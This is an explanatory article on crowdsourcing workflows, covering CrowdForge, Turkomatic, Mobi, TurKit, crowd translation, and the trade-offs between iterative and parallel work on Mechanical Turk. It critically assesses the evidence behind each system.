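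BudgetFix also has a mathematical guarantee that the chance of a wrong result falls as the budget grows. The guarantee assumes that a voter is more likely than not to accept a correct fix and to reject a wrong one. That is plausible for a planted spelling mistake but much less certain for shortening, where voters in the original study let through almost half of the ungrammatical rewrites.

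## Writing an article by outline, facts and paragraphs

Find-fix-verify needs an existing text. To write a new article, someone first has to decide what it will cover, and others then have to find the information and turn it into prose. Carnegie Mellon University's *Crowd Workers Are Not Online Shakespeares* (2011) introduced CrowdForge, a system that Aniket Kittur, Robert Kraut and Boris Smus built to organise such work on MTurk.

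Smus's *Crowdsourcing articles with mechanical turk* describes simpler methods that the university had already tried. A student set up a wiki where workers could write articles together, but few finished the job, even for high pay. Interviews with workers in Pittsburgh suggested that they were used to short, repetitive tasks and that writing an article required them to concentrate for too long. Smus's team then put an opening paragraph into a document that several people could edit at once. It paid workers 25 cents to take part and offered five cents each time they came back, up to a dollar. The articles cost under ten dollars each. They generally improved with each pass, and workers quickly corrected errors that the team had planted, but the quality was still quite low. Smus suggested that giving workers an outline and having them expand each point might help.

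### Partition, map and reduce

CrowdForge's structure comes from MapReduce, a method Google used to spread large computations over many machines. A partition step divides a task into parts, a map step has workers process each part separately, and a reduce step merges the results. CastingWords had already divided recordings in a similar way, but Smus points out in *CrowdForge* that software could do the cutting and joining there. Planning an article takes human judgment, so CrowdForge had workers do the partition and reduce steps too, and the designer did not need to know in advance how many parts there would be.

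In one test, a worker outlined an article about New York City with seven headings: brief history, getting there, basic layout, neighborhoods, getting around, attractions and ethnic diversity. For each heading, the program asked several workers for one fact each and the web address where they had found it. The researchers required the address to encourage careful research. Another worker then wrote a paragraph from the facts for that heading. Finally, the program joined the paragraphs end to end.

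The article had 955 words, took 36 tasks and cost $3.15. If one worker wrote each paragraph, 28 of the tasks were for collecting facts, or four per section.

The researchers could have asked one worker to research and write each paragraph, but they thought this was too much work for a microtask. Separating research from writing made each task cheaper and brought in facts from several people. The sections on getting there and getting around might still repeat each other, but some repetition is acceptable in a city guide.

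### Group articles against single writers

The researchers made five articles about New York City in this way. They also paid eight workers to write an article alone, each for about the same amount as a whole group. Fifteen other workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, its spelling and grammar, its structure, and how much they liked it. Each rater saw only one article. Workers also rated the entry on New York City in Simple English Wikipedia, an edition written in basic English.

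| | Articles | Average length | Cost per article | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 5 | 658 words | $3.26 | 4.01 |
| Single writer | 8 | 393 words | $3.05 | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 1 | – | – | 3.95 |

The group articles also varied less in quality, and fewer of them were poor.

This test was fairer than most because each person writing alone was paid as much as a whole group, but it was small. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time. Based on the reported statistics, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to half a point. All 13 articles were about the same city, which may be easier to research and divide into sections than other topics.

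Length may explain part of the gap, since the group articles were two thirds longer and raters may have taken length as a sign of quality. A single writer on a flat fee had little reason to write more, while CrowdForge paid for every additional fact and paragraph. Asking the single writers for 650 words might have narrowed the gap. The raters also judged how well an article used facts, not whether the facts were true.

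The researchers did not test buying several whole articles at a lower price and choosing the best. That approach looks promising here because the single writers' articles varied more in quality.

Kittur told Carnegie Mellon University that the study showed crowds could do creative work, not that they could make articles cheaper. He suggested that others might use the same method with an organisation's own writers or an existing network of freelancers.

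### Choosing an outline or merging several

One of the five group articles had a bad outline, which spoiled the rest of the article. Workers looked for facts under the headings they received, others turned those facts into paragraphs, and nobody could change the headings later. The workflow was especially prone to this kind of cascading error because only one worker wrote each outline.

A requester can reduce this risk by buying several outlines. Workers can then vote for the best one, or one worker can combine them. To test combining, the researchers asked 20 workers for outlines of an article about the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The researchers then made 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a new worker to merge. These workers could use anything from the three outlines but could not add anything new.

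Other workers then compared the 20 originals with the 20 merged outlines in pairs and chose the outline in each pair that would make the better article. They first had to identify matching elements in the two outlines, so that they would read both. They preferred the merged outline 61 percent of the time. Seven originals won at most 35 percent of their comparisons, while no merged outline did that badly. The best original won 74 percent of its comparisons, and three merged outlines did better, including one that won 90 percent.

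The researchers concluded that merging can be more effective than voting, but they compared merged outlines with all the originals, including bad ones that voters would probably have rejected, rather than with outlines chosen by vote. If voters could always recognise the best of three outlines, their choice would beat a fourth, drawn at random, three times in four, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Real judges disagree, so the chosen outline would win less often, but it might still win more than 61 percent of the time.

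The experiment supports merging as a protection against bad outlines. A worker who doesn't combine the three outlines can still copy the best one. The experiment doesn't show whether the merged outlines would have led to better articles, since the workers judged only the outlines.

### A table comparing cars

The researchers also used CrowdForge to help an imaginary suburban family choose a car for driving two children to and from school and taking occasional road trips. One worker listed criteria, such as safety and reliability, and another listed cars to consider, such as the Honda Odyssey. The program used the two lists as the rows and columns of an empty table. Workers then found facts for individual cells, such as the safety of the Odyssey, and others condensed each cell's facts into a sentence.

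The number of tasks in such a table grows quickly. With *c* criteria, *k* cars and *f* facts per cell, and one worker to write each sentence, it takes

2 + *c* × *k* × (*f* + 1)

tasks. Four criteria, four cars and two facts per cell make 50 tasks, and a fifth criterion adds another 12.

The actual table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get a single worker to produce a similar table alone, even when they offered more than the whole group had earned. This is good evidence that splitting a job can get it done on MTurk when no worker there will take on the whole job. The table's quality is less certain, because the researchers had raters score the articles but not the table. A comparison table also suits this method unusually well, because a worker can research one cell without knowing what the others contain.

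### Turning a scientific paper into a news story

For their hardest trial, the researchers worked with two science journalists, Jim Giles and MacGregor Campbell, to have a crowd report on a scientific paper. They thought it might fail and wanted to find out where. CJR's *Testing the Limits of Crowdsourcing* (2011) described the plan beforehand and predicted it would probably be a disaster. Workers would identify experts on the paper's subject and find their email addresses. A program would send the experts general questions that Giles had written, and workers would choose quotations from the replies. The news organisation ProPublica had advised journalists to avoid MTurk for tasks that required specialist knowledge or had several correct answers, and this one did both.

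In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had 14,341 people download unfamiliar songs from an artificial music market, either with or without knowing what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success both more unequal and harder to predict.

The researchers and journalists divided the story into its usual parts, such as an opening, an account of the experiments, quotations and implications. Some steps took several attempts to make small enough. For the opening, they first gave workers the whole paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for one task. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract, along with another paper's abstract and a finished opening based on it. The researchers found that such examples made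 the goal much clearer than instructions could. For the account of the experiments, some workers picked out the passages about each experiment, and others summarised one experiment each.

The whole process took 31 subtasks and 262 contributions from workers, and cost about $100. That is about 38 cents per contribution, compared with nine cents per task for the New York articles, not counting the time spent designing and revising the steps. A later system from Kittur's group, the Knowledge Accelerator, also cost about $100 per article. Carnegie Mellon University reported that evaluators rated the system's answers to 11 questions above leading web pages, except travel sites.

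Salganik rated 16 openings and eight descriptions of the research on a scale from 1 to 7, as did a professional journalist, a graduate student and one of the researchers behind the study. The openings averaged from 1.25 to 6.25. The descriptions did worse, with averages from 1.8 to 4.4. Salganik thought the best work was not very different from what a high-quality newspaper would print, but the worst was "pretty bad". The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings included the main point, that social influence helps determine success. Some of the prose was muddled, but the journalist thought an editor could fix that as long as the content was right.

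None of the openings or descriptions mentioned that success had become harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues put unpredictability in both the title and the abstract, so the workers who wrote the openings had not simply missed the relevant page. Salganik said that many professional reporters had missed this finding too. The journalist suggested that the finding mattered more to other scientists than to ordinary readers.

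Whatever the reason, voting could not have corrected the omission, because voters can choose only among the versions they receive and every version lacked the same finding. Someone would have had to compare the drafts with the paper's main results to catch it. The ratings also covered separate pieces of the story, so they don't measure how well the pieces worked together.

### When the researchers expected the method to fail

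The researchers named several conditions under which CrowdForge would fail or cost more than it was worth. Some work does not divide into pieces small enough for a microtask. In the journalism trial, a worker still had to read and summarise an entire experiment, and the researchers thought longer or more complex experiments would have given worse results. Other work can be divided, but only at an unreasonable cost, and their example was splitting an article into single sentences and paying workers to combine them into paragraphs.

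The method also assumes that workers can do the pieces independently. In the New York workflow, several workers could submit the same fact. Showing them one another's facts would reduce duplication, but each person would have more to read, and early answers might narrow what later workers looked for. The researchers thought that independent work followed by merging might suit brainstorming better, while other tasks would benefit from workers building on earlier results.

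Their software let workers choose the parts of an article, but the designer still had to specify every stage. The software could not repeat a stage or divide a part again if that part proved too large. Later systems let workers divide the task at every level. For work that could not be split, the researchers recommended hiring more skilled or motivated people through another market, such as the freelance site oDesk.

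### Translating, editing and choosing

Researchers can measure quality more clearly in crowd translation, because they can compare the results with professional translations of the same text. In *Crowdsourcing Translation*, Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) paid MTurk workers to translate 1,792 Urdu sentences into English. The sentences came from news and other online sources, and each already had four professional translations.

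The first round produced one translation per sentence, but the quality was low, probably because many workers had pasted the Urdu into translation software. In the second round, the researchers showed the Urdu as images, which workers could not copy, and collected three more translations of each sentence. Workers in the United States then edited the translations into better English. Other workers ranked the four unedited translations of each sentence by fluency. The edited versions brought the total to 14 candidates per sentence.

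A program scored each candidate and chose the one with the highest score. The score combined the workers' rankings with signs of natural English, similarity to the other translations, and information about the translator, such as native language and location. It also took into account how closely each worker's translations matched the professional ones on a tenth of the data.

Zaidan and Callison-Burch measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences it shares with reference translations. They scored each professional's translations against those of the other three to find out what score to expect from a professional.

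| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Machine translation system | 26.91 |
| Crowd translations, without selection | 28.13 |
| Crowd translation most similar to the others | 34.41 |
| Crowd translation with the best average rank | 36.64 |
| Full scoring method, unedited translations only | 37.96 |
| Full scoring method, including edited versions | 39.06 |
| Professional translators | 42.38 |

Most of the gain came from choosing well among whole translations, which added nearly ten points, compared with about one from editing. The researchers scored 38.67 when they considered edits of only each sentence's top-ranked translation. They therefore recommended collecting several translations, ranking them, and editing only the best, which saves most of the money spent on editing.

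Yan, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, got better results from the same edits. Their program ranked translations higher if they resembled other candidates and came from a good translator-editor pair. It rated each pair by the translations they had produced, and repeated the calculation until the scores settled. This method reached 41.43 with edited versions and 38.88 without them, compared with 42.51 for professionals on slightly different data. The researchers used the professional translations to tune one setting, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new text.

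Yan and colleagues found that good editors improved translations of every quality, especially poor ones, while the weakest editors moved translations further from the professional versions. The editors could not read Urdu, but they could sometimes work out the meaning from clumsy English. One translator wrote that Taliban pamphlets "had been read in the announcements" in mosques. The editor changed this to say that someone had read a pamphlet out over the loudspeakers, which matched the professional translation.

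However, an editor cannot correct a mistranslation that reads naturally. One worker turned a neutral headline about a new American strategy on Iran into one about "evil strategies", and nothing in the English sentence shows that the translator added "evil". The workers who ranked translations by fluency had the same problem.

The crowd work cost under $1,500, and the professional translations used for scoring would have added about $1,000. One complete professional translation would have cost around $10,000 at the 30 cents per word that Zaidan and Callison-Burch assumed. The crowd version that came close to professional quality therefore cost about a quarter of the professional price. They describe crowd translation as more than ten times cheaper, which is true of a single unchecked translation at half a cent per word.

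## Letting workers divide the task themselves

CrowdForge let a worker write an article's outline, but its designers still had to plan the stages of each new kind of job. Someone who wants a single essay or a plan for one weekend will not design and test a workflow for it. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 107 papers, 68 of them on crowd workflows. They noted that a workflow takes effort to create and oversee, as well as money and time.

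If workers could both plan and do the job, the requester would only have to describe the result. The same software could then work for writing an essay, planning a trip or drafting a business plan.

### One rule for every task

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann tried this in *Turkomatic* (2011). Their system accepted a request in ordinary language and applied the same procedure to it, whatever the subject:

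1. A worker reads the task and judges whether it is worth doing at the offered price.
2. If the task is too large for the price, the worker divides it into smaller ones.
3. The program treats each smaller task as a new request and goes back to the first step.
4. Once a task is small enough, another worker solves it.
5. When all the pieces of a task have solutions, another worker merges them.

The procedure is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to its own results. This produces a tree, with the original request at the top and the tasks that workers solve at the ends of the branches. Unlike CrowdForge, the procedure can divide a part again as often as necessary. The payment offered determines the size of the pieces, because workers keep dividing the work until they would accept that payment for a piece.

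Planning costs money. If workers divide a request into three pieces and each of those into three more, the resulting tree has 13 tasks, nine of which must be solved directly. Judging all 13, solving nine and merging four times takes 26 microtasks, without any checking. Another level of division brings the total to 80.

More divisions also mean more chances for a bad one, and bad divisions near the top of the tree do the most damage. If each division has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, all four divisions in the smaller tree will be sound about two-thirds of the time, but all 13 in the larger tree only about a quarter of the time.

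Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann reported two evaluations in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012). Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when requesters could watch workers build the tree, rewrite tasks and solutions, and ask for new solutions to parts of the tree.

This supports having workers help with the planning more than leaving it to them. The requester knows what the finished work is for, and each correction adds some of that knowledge to the tree. But supervision takes up the requester's time, which the system was meant to save.

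### A good division and a bad one

Suppose a requester asks for a 600-word essay that persuades shop owners to support closing Market Street to cars on Saturdays. Two workers might divide it like this:

| Poor division | Better division |
|---|---|
| Research the topic. | In 200 words, tell shop owners what happened to sales in two towns that closed a shopping street to cars. Give sources. |
| Write the essay. | In 200 words, explain to shop owners how customers and delivery vans would reach them if Market Street closed to cars on Saturdays. |
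| Make it persuasive. | In 150 words, propose to shop owners a three-month trial of closing Market Street to cars on Saturdays, and say how the town would measure its effect on sales. |

In the better division, the worker who merges the pieces has 50 words left for an opening.

A worker asked to divide an essay task may return "Write the essay" as one of the pieces, which is the original task with the details removed. The next worker can write the whole essay, so that the division has saved nothing, or divide it again. If every worker divides it in the same way, each round produces another "Write the essay" and the tree of tasks never ends. Each round also uses five microtasks: one to divide the essay, and two each to judge and solve the other pieces. Software can stop this by limiting the depth of the tree, but the essay would still be unwritten. A better safeguard would be to compare each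 new piece with the tasks above it and reject any that is no smaller.

The subtask "Research the topic" fails because a worker who sees only those words does not know the topic, how much to find or what to hand in. The requester can catch this by reading each subtask without looking at the rest of the tree. "Make it persuasive" has the same fault. Workers also cannot start on it until the essay exists, so the program must post it later than the others.

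The requester should also check which piece covers each requirement in the original request. In the poor division, no piece mentions the shop owners, the Saturdays or the 600 words. These checks take a minute or two and can happen before anyone has researched or written anything. The requester could also pay another worker to do them, provided that worker sees both the original request and the pieces.

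The better division can still go wrong. If sales fell in both towns, a careful worker will report it, and the essay will begin with an argument against its own proposal. A single author would notice and perhaps build the case on safety or clean air instead. In the tree, another worker may already be proposing a trial that measures sales. Only the research could reveal this problem, so someone has to be able to change the plan after the work has begun.

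### Goals without a merge

One way to make planning easier is to require a simpler final product. *Towards Large-Scale Collaborative Planning* (Law and Zhang, 2011) describes CrowdPlan, which starts from the broad mission behind a web search, such as taking up running. Search engines work best with specific queries, so a person with such a mission has to work out what to search for. CrowdPlan has people break the mission into goals, then retrieves search results for each one.

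Law and Zhang reported that CrowdPlan gave users varied results they could act on and a useful outline of how to accomplish their mission. The goals it produces need to fit together much less closely than the sections of an essay. If two goals overlap, the user sees some similar links, and if a goal makes no sense, the user can ignore it. CrowdPlan shows that people can suggest useful parts of a task, which is easier than dividing it so that strangers' work adds up to a finished product.

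### Planning on a shared page

A day trip is harder to divide than a list of goals. Two hours in a museum leave less time for everything else, and moving lunch across town changes the travel times before and after it. In *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*, Zhang, Law and colleagues (2012) argued that the usual method of dividing the work and merging the results does not suit such tasks, because the requirements apply to the whole plan. They built Mobi, in which every worker sees and can change the whole itinerary.

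They also had a reason to avoid planning strictly from the top down. In an earlier experiment on planning errands, people started by putting individual errands in order, noticed that some formed a cluster, and then rethought the larger plan. A fixed tree makes it hard to go back and forth like this.

In Mobi, a traveller describes the trip in ordinary language and can add numerical limits, such as at most two museum visits or at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Workers see a list of everyone's ideas beside the current itinerary and a map. They can add, edit, move or remove activities. The program calculates travel times and lists violations of the limits, such as a missing lunch or a day that runs past 9 p.m., as to-do items.

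Workers put each activity into the traveller's categories, and the program counts activities or adds up hours, so it does not need a definition of "artsy". The check is only as accurate as the workers' labels, so if a worker files a shopping centre under "artsy", the program will count it as artsy.

### What the to-do list changed

Zhang and colleagues wrote day trips for eight American cities and posted each one on MTurk in two versions, with and without the to-do items. Both versions used the same shared page. Workers earned 15 cents per task and could submit after making a contribution of any size.

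| Average number of tasks until the itinerary first met | With to-do items | Without |
|---|---|---|
| all the traveller's numerical limits | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| those limits and the length of the day | 22.5 | 45.4 |

At 15 cents per task, meeting the traveller's limits cost about $2.50 with the to-do items and $5.90 without them. The real gap is larger, because some itineraries without to-do items had not met every limit when the experiment ended, and the researchers counted only the tasks completed by then. The averages are rough because they cover only eight cities, but a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

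A later edit can break a limit that the itinerary already met. With the to-do items, a broken limit lasted an average of 5.6 tasks, compared with 10.5 without them. On the Chicago trip, a worker who saw the items broke a limit while editing, then kept editing until the itinerary met every limit. Without the items, a similar break went uncorrected for a long time. In *AI-MIX*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues conclude more generally from such systems that even primitive automated oversight makes people who plan as a crowd significantly more effective.

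Workers built on one another's ideas. Nearly half of their edits to the list of ideas changed an existing idea, and 72 percent of those changed someone else's. Most of these edits adjusted how long an activity would take, but some corrected a description or a location. In the four cities for which Zhang and colleagues gave details, 15 to 21 people worked on each trip, and five to eight of them had suggested something in the final itinerary. Workers could also leave notes, such as "why are we eating so much dinner?", but they rarely did.

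The experiment shows that the to-do items helped people who already shared a page. It did not compare the shared page with a divided workflow or with one person planning alone. The four itineraries cost between $4.65 and $9.60 each, including improvements made after they had met every limit. At $2 an hour, that would pay one person for between two and five hours, a long time to plan a single day. The shared page also works only if the plan is small. These itineraries had 10 to 13 activities, so a new worker could quickly see the whole day, which would be impossible with a long report.

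### What travellers thought of the plans

Zhang and colleagues then used university mailing lists to recruit people who were planning a real trip to a large American city, and reported on ten of them. The travellers rated the suggested activities 4.03 out of 5 on average, and all ten said the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Seven said they would be likely to use such a tool again. Three followed the plan or used ideas from it on their trips, although one of them had to change all the restaurants.

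The travellers received $30 each and had no other plan to compare with Mobi's, so their ratings may be generous. Their complaints are more informative. One said the plan packed far too much into a single day, and another had not expected to travel so much between uptown and downtown. A third, who was too young to drink, got a suggestion involving wine. Zhang and colleagues attributed such problems partly to requirements that the travellers had taken for granted and never written down.

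### Careless work and missing knowledge

Workers may produce poor results because they made little effort or because they did not know enough about the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly distinguish problems that come from workers, such as fatigue, from those that come from the workflow, such as cascading errors and a lack of coherence.

Mobi had a few careless or dishonest workers. Some added an activity without a description or location, and others stretched one contribution over two or three paid tasks. This did little harm to the plans, since other workers ignored, completed or removed the poor entries. The same behaviour could do more damage in a recursive tree, because a worker who divides an essay into "beginning", "middle" and "end" just to collect the payment determines what everyone below will do. Paying several workers to divide the same task offers some protection,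 as it does with CrowdForge's outlines.

Paying more workers to divide the task does not help if they all lack the same information. Even conscientious workers will leave out shop owners if nobody has told them that the readers are shop owners. A requester who is unsure whether a fault comes from carelessness or missing information can give the same task to another worker and include the information. If the fault disappears, the first worker was probably not careless.

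The Mobi experiment did something close to this on a larger scale. Workers from the same market did the same job for the same pay, and showing workers a list of unmet requirements cut the number of tasks needed by more than half. Those without the list could open the traveller's description and check the limits, but they had to find the information and do the sums themselves, which is a lot to expect for 15 cents.

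Zhang and colleagues also entered two of the travellers' complaints as to-do items, one to stay in midtown and the other to limit the day to one island. Within a few tasks, workers had removed the offending activities, moved meals to reasonable hours, and replaced a downtown concert with a Broadway show in midtown.

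## Running workers in sequence or in parallel

Mobi used an iterative process, in which each worker sees what earlier workers have made and improves it. CrowdForge gathered facts in a parallel process, in which several workers answer without seeing one another's answers and someone else then combines them. A requester paying for six contributions to a photo description or a list of names can use either process. Parallel workers can all start at once, whereas each worker in a sequence has to wait for the one before, so a sequence is worth using only if it gives a better result.

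### Programs that wait for people

Greg Little, then a doctoral student at MIT, created TurKit, a JavaScript toolkit for writing programs that run workers in sequence or in parallel. According to MIT Technology Review (2010), Soylent's developers used TurKit to build their word-processor add-in.

With TurKit, a programmer could write a loop that asked a worker for an idea, added it to a list and showed the list to the next worker. Little, Chilton and colleagues explained in *TurKit* why this had been difficult. A typical task took between 30 seconds and an hour, so a program with many tasks might run for days. If an error or a restart stopped the program, it lost the answers in its memory, and the programmer had to pay for them again to rerun it.

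TurKit avoided this by saving the result of every costly step in a database. The programmer marked each such step with a function called *once*, which carried out the step the first time the program reached it and returned the saved result on later runs. The rest of the program took little time to repeat, so TurKit could start again from the first line and quickly get back to where it had stopped.

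A program might ask one worker to describe a photograph and a second worker to improve the description. The first run posts the first task and stops because there is no answer yet. TurKit runs the program again at intervals. Once the first worker has answered, the next run stores the description in a database, posts the second task and stops again. A later run reads the stored description instead of paying for it again, and collects the improved version. Little and colleagues called this "crash-and-rerun" programming because the program crashed on purpose whenever it had to wait.

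The method works only if every run reaches the marked steps in the same order. If the program picks a photograph at random, the programmer has to mark that choice with *once* too. Otherwise the next run might pick a different photograph and pair it with the wrong description. The method also lets a programmer write half a workflow, read the answers, and then decide what the other half should do.

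### Describing photographs

In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues used TurKit to compare iterative and parallel processes on three jobs, with the same number of paid contributions in each.

For the first job, they chose 30 photographs and had six workers per process describe each one in at most 500 characters, for 2 cents per description. Workers in the iterative process started from the best description so far, while those in the parallel process started from an empty box. After each new version in the iterative process, five workers voted on whether it was better than the old one, for 1 cent per vote. The parallel process used the same number of votes to find the best of its six descriptions. Each final description therefore cost 37 cents, including 25 cents for votes.

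Other workers then rated the final descriptions from 1 to 10, giving each description ten ratings. The iterative descriptions averaged 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4. If the processes were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to one point.

One sequence began with a single line about lightning near a tree and a building. The fourth worker cut some detail and added "wonderful capture of the nature", and voters rejected that version four to one. The final description covered the colour of the sky, the silhouettes of the trees and the branches of the lightning. It scored 8.7, compared with 7.2 for the parallel description of the same photograph.

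The iterative descriptions averaged 336 characters and the parallel ones 241, and raters preferred longer descriptions. Once Little and colleagues controlled for length, the difference in ratings between the two processes disappeared. The improvement was still real, because the instructions asked for a factual description and a longer one can hold more facts. But a requester might get the same benefit by asking each writer for at least 300 characters.

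Low pay may also have helped the iterative process. Workers in both processes spent an average of 211 seconds on a description, which comes to about 34 cents an hour, and at that rate they had little reason to write a full description from scratch. In the iterative process, they could add to someone else's text instead. Most did, though 17 percent ignored the text they received and started again.

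### Naming companies

For the second job, the researchers invented six companies. Six workers per process each suggested five names for each company, again for 2 cents. Those in the iterative process saw all the names earlier workers had suggested. After removing 14 duplicates, the researchers had 166 names from the iterative process and 180 from the parallel one, and they collected ten ratings of each name.

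The iterative names averaged 6.4 and the parallel names 6.2. Names from the last worker in each sequence, who had seen the most examples, averaged 6.7, significantly higher than the parallel names (p = 0.02). This test probably overstates the evidence because it treats every name as independent, although each worker supplied five at a time.

The parallel process nevertheless produced the highest-rated name for four of the six companies. For a headphone company, the best parallel name, "music brain", scored 8.3, while the best iterative name, "Easy on the Ears", scored 7.3. The ratings of parallel names also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 compared with 0.82 for iterative names.

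Workers who saw earlier names tended to imitate them. In one sequence, for an online chat company, the first worker put "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. In the parallel process, the first three workers used it in only three of their fifteen names. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Little and colleagues cited research from 1958 suggesting that people come up with better ideas when they work alone and combine the results than when they brainstorm as a group.

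### Reading blurred text

In the third job, workers transcribed blurred passages. The researchers wrote twelve passages themselves, so that nobody could find them on the web, and blurred them until some words were illegible on their own. In each process, sixteen workers per passage typed what they could into a box under each word. Each worker earned 5 cents, for a total of 80 cents per passage. In the iterative process, the boxes already held the latest guesses. For each word, a program chose the most common of the sixteen answers.

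The iterative process got 65 percent of words right and the parallel one 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). But workers who saw earlier guesses finished faster, averaging 130 seconds instead of 159.

In one sequence, an early mistake misled later workers. The passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but by the eighth worker the transcription read roughly "Please do ask anything you need". Eight more workers changed little, and the final accuracy was 30 percent. Several people in the parallel process deciphered the whole passage almost perfectly, so the text was readable despite the blur.

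A wrong reading that makes sense is hard to correct one word at a time. Someone who replaced "ask" with the correct "not" would have made the sentence less coherent unless they also found "touch". A worker on another passage said the filled-in words made it hard to see anything else.

When workers run in sequence, choosing the most common answer makes the problem worse. If the first worker guesses "ask" and fifteen others leave it unchanged, the program counts sixteen votes, although only one person may have come up with it. In reCAPTCHA, by contrast, visitors who agreed on a word had each read it without seeing the others' answers.

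The voting rule may also explain the iterative process's small lead. If the program had chosen the correct guess whenever at least one worker had made it, the parallel process would have scored 76 percent and the iterative one 71 percent. That difference could also be due to chance, but it suggests that the parallel workers had found correct words that the program did not choose.

### How much the best of several drafts gains

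Suppose that a requester collects *n* independent drafts and that their quality follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The best draft then has an average quality of

*μ* + *e*ₙ*σ*,

where *e*ₙ depends only on the number of drafts. That assumes perfect raters. If their ratings have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the average gain shrinks to *r* × *e*ₙ*σ*.

| Independent drafts | Gain over the mean, perfect raters | Gain, ratings that correlate 0.5 with quality |
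|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 0.28*σ* |
| 6 | 1.27*σ* | 0.63*σ* |
| 16 | 1.77*σ* | 0.88*σ* |
| 30 | 2.04*σ* | 1.02*σ* |

The gain grows slowly with the number of drafts. Thirty drafts cost five times as much as six but add only another 0.78 standard deviations, even with perfect raters. With six drafts, raising the raters' correlation from 0.5 to 1 adds nearly as much.

Choosing the best of several drafts gains less when the drafts resemble one another. If the quality of any two has a correlation of *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of six is only 0.90 standard deviations above the mean. Showing people one another's ideas therefore has a drawback when the requester needs a single excellent one.

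A sequence can also gain by keeping only the revisions that improve the work. Suppose that each revision changes the quality by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, so that half of all revisions do harm. Without voting, the average quality stays the same, but if voters always keep the better version, each revision adds an average of 0.40*s*, and five add 2.0*s*. Six workers in sequence then beat the best of six independent drafts if *s* is more than about 0.64*σ*. The calculation assumes that the fifth revision is as useful as the first, which is plausible for a description that still lacks detail but much less so for a blurred passage that everyone has misread.

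The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the company names. Given the means and spreads that Little and colleagues measured, the best of 30 names for a company would average about 8.1 in either process. Even if neither process were better, a given one would win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. The experiment is better evidence that seeing earlier names reduces variety than it is that working alone produces a better winning name.

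### Two sequences that check each other

Liem, Zhang and Chen (2011), in *An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription*, tried to combine the advantages of running workers in sequence and in parallel. They cut recordings into ten-second clips and assigned each clip's transcribers alternately to two sequences. Each person could edit the last two transcripts from their own sequence but never saw those from the other.

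A program scored each new transcript from 0 to 10 by how closely it matched the last two in the hidden sequence. A transcript that differed from them in a fifth of the characters scored about 8, and the program rejected any that differed by more than half. The program started with a transcript from speech-recognition software, which nobody saw, so that it had something to compare the first human transcript with.

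Scoring people against the hidden sequence gave them a reason to correct mistakes. If the program had scored them against the transcripts they could see, they could have earned full marks by copying. Liem and colleagues saw a related problem at CastingWords, where a worker sometimes graded the transcript they were about to improve. The worker's pay depended on how much the grade rose, so they had a reason to grade the original too low.

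A clip was finished when four transcripts in a row matched, two from each sequence. The program then joined neighbouring clips in pairs and had people correct the text around the join, where the cut might have split a word. In one case, they changed "fa arms" back to "farms".

Liem and colleagues ran the system as an online game and recruited 147 Harvard undergraduates to play it. In a week, players produced 549 transcripts, and the results had 96.6 percent of words right. The transcript of one clip began as "red, red, red", became "Fred, Fred, Fred", and by the fourth version was correctly "Rhett, Rhett, Rhett". When players edited a faulty transcript, they made it more accurate 63 percent of the time. A parallel version of the game got 93.6 percent of words right.

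This comparison is weak evidence for the two-sequence design. The parallel game used different clips in a different week and gave players random scores, so they had no reward for accuracy. The researchers also described no step for choosing or combining its transcripts, which a fair parallel process would need. In an earlier study they cite, the best of three independent transcripts fell 13 percent short of professional accuracy, while a randomly chosen one fell as much as 23 percent short. But the parallel game may have had easier clips, since its players did better than those who wrote the first transcripts in the other game.

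Agreement between the sequences was also only a modest sign of accuracy. Clips on which they agreed were 97.4 percent correct, compared with 95.5 percent for the rest. Players tended to write what a speaker should have said, for example by correcting grammar, and players in separate sequences could make the same correction.

### Choosing a process for a task

Several people can also work on one result at the same time, as in the shared document that Smus's team tried before CrowdForge. *Effects of simultaneous and sequential work structures on distributed collaborative interdependent tasks* (André, Kraut and Kittur, 2014) examines both this arrangement and sequential work for tasks whose parts depend on one another. Unlike workers in a parallel process, people in this arrangement can respond to one another while they work, so the experiments with independent workers do not predict how well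 it will do.

*Understanding Crowdsourcing Workflow* (Goto, Ishida and Lin, 2016) models the choice between iterative and parallel work. The model accounts for how much workers differ in ability, how hard the task is to improve and what the requester prefers, and a search algorithm finds the best mixture of the two. The more workers differed, the more parallel work the best mixture contained. This fits the formula for the best of several drafts, in which a larger *σ* means a larger gain. The best mixture also contained more sequential work when workers' average ability was far from the middle of the range. The formula cannot explain that result, because the mean has no effect on how far the best draft stands above the others.

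Taken together, the experiments suggest the following choices:

| Task | Process | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text that improves as people add to it, such as a factual description | Sequence, with a vote after each change | Fairly good: a controlled test on 30 photographs, though the gain came with extra length |
| Names or ideas, when one excellent result is enough | Parallel, if raters can recognise the best | Weak for a better winner, stronger for greater variety |
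| Whole translations of uneven quality | Parallel, then edit the best | Good: choosing among Urdu translations gained far more than editing |
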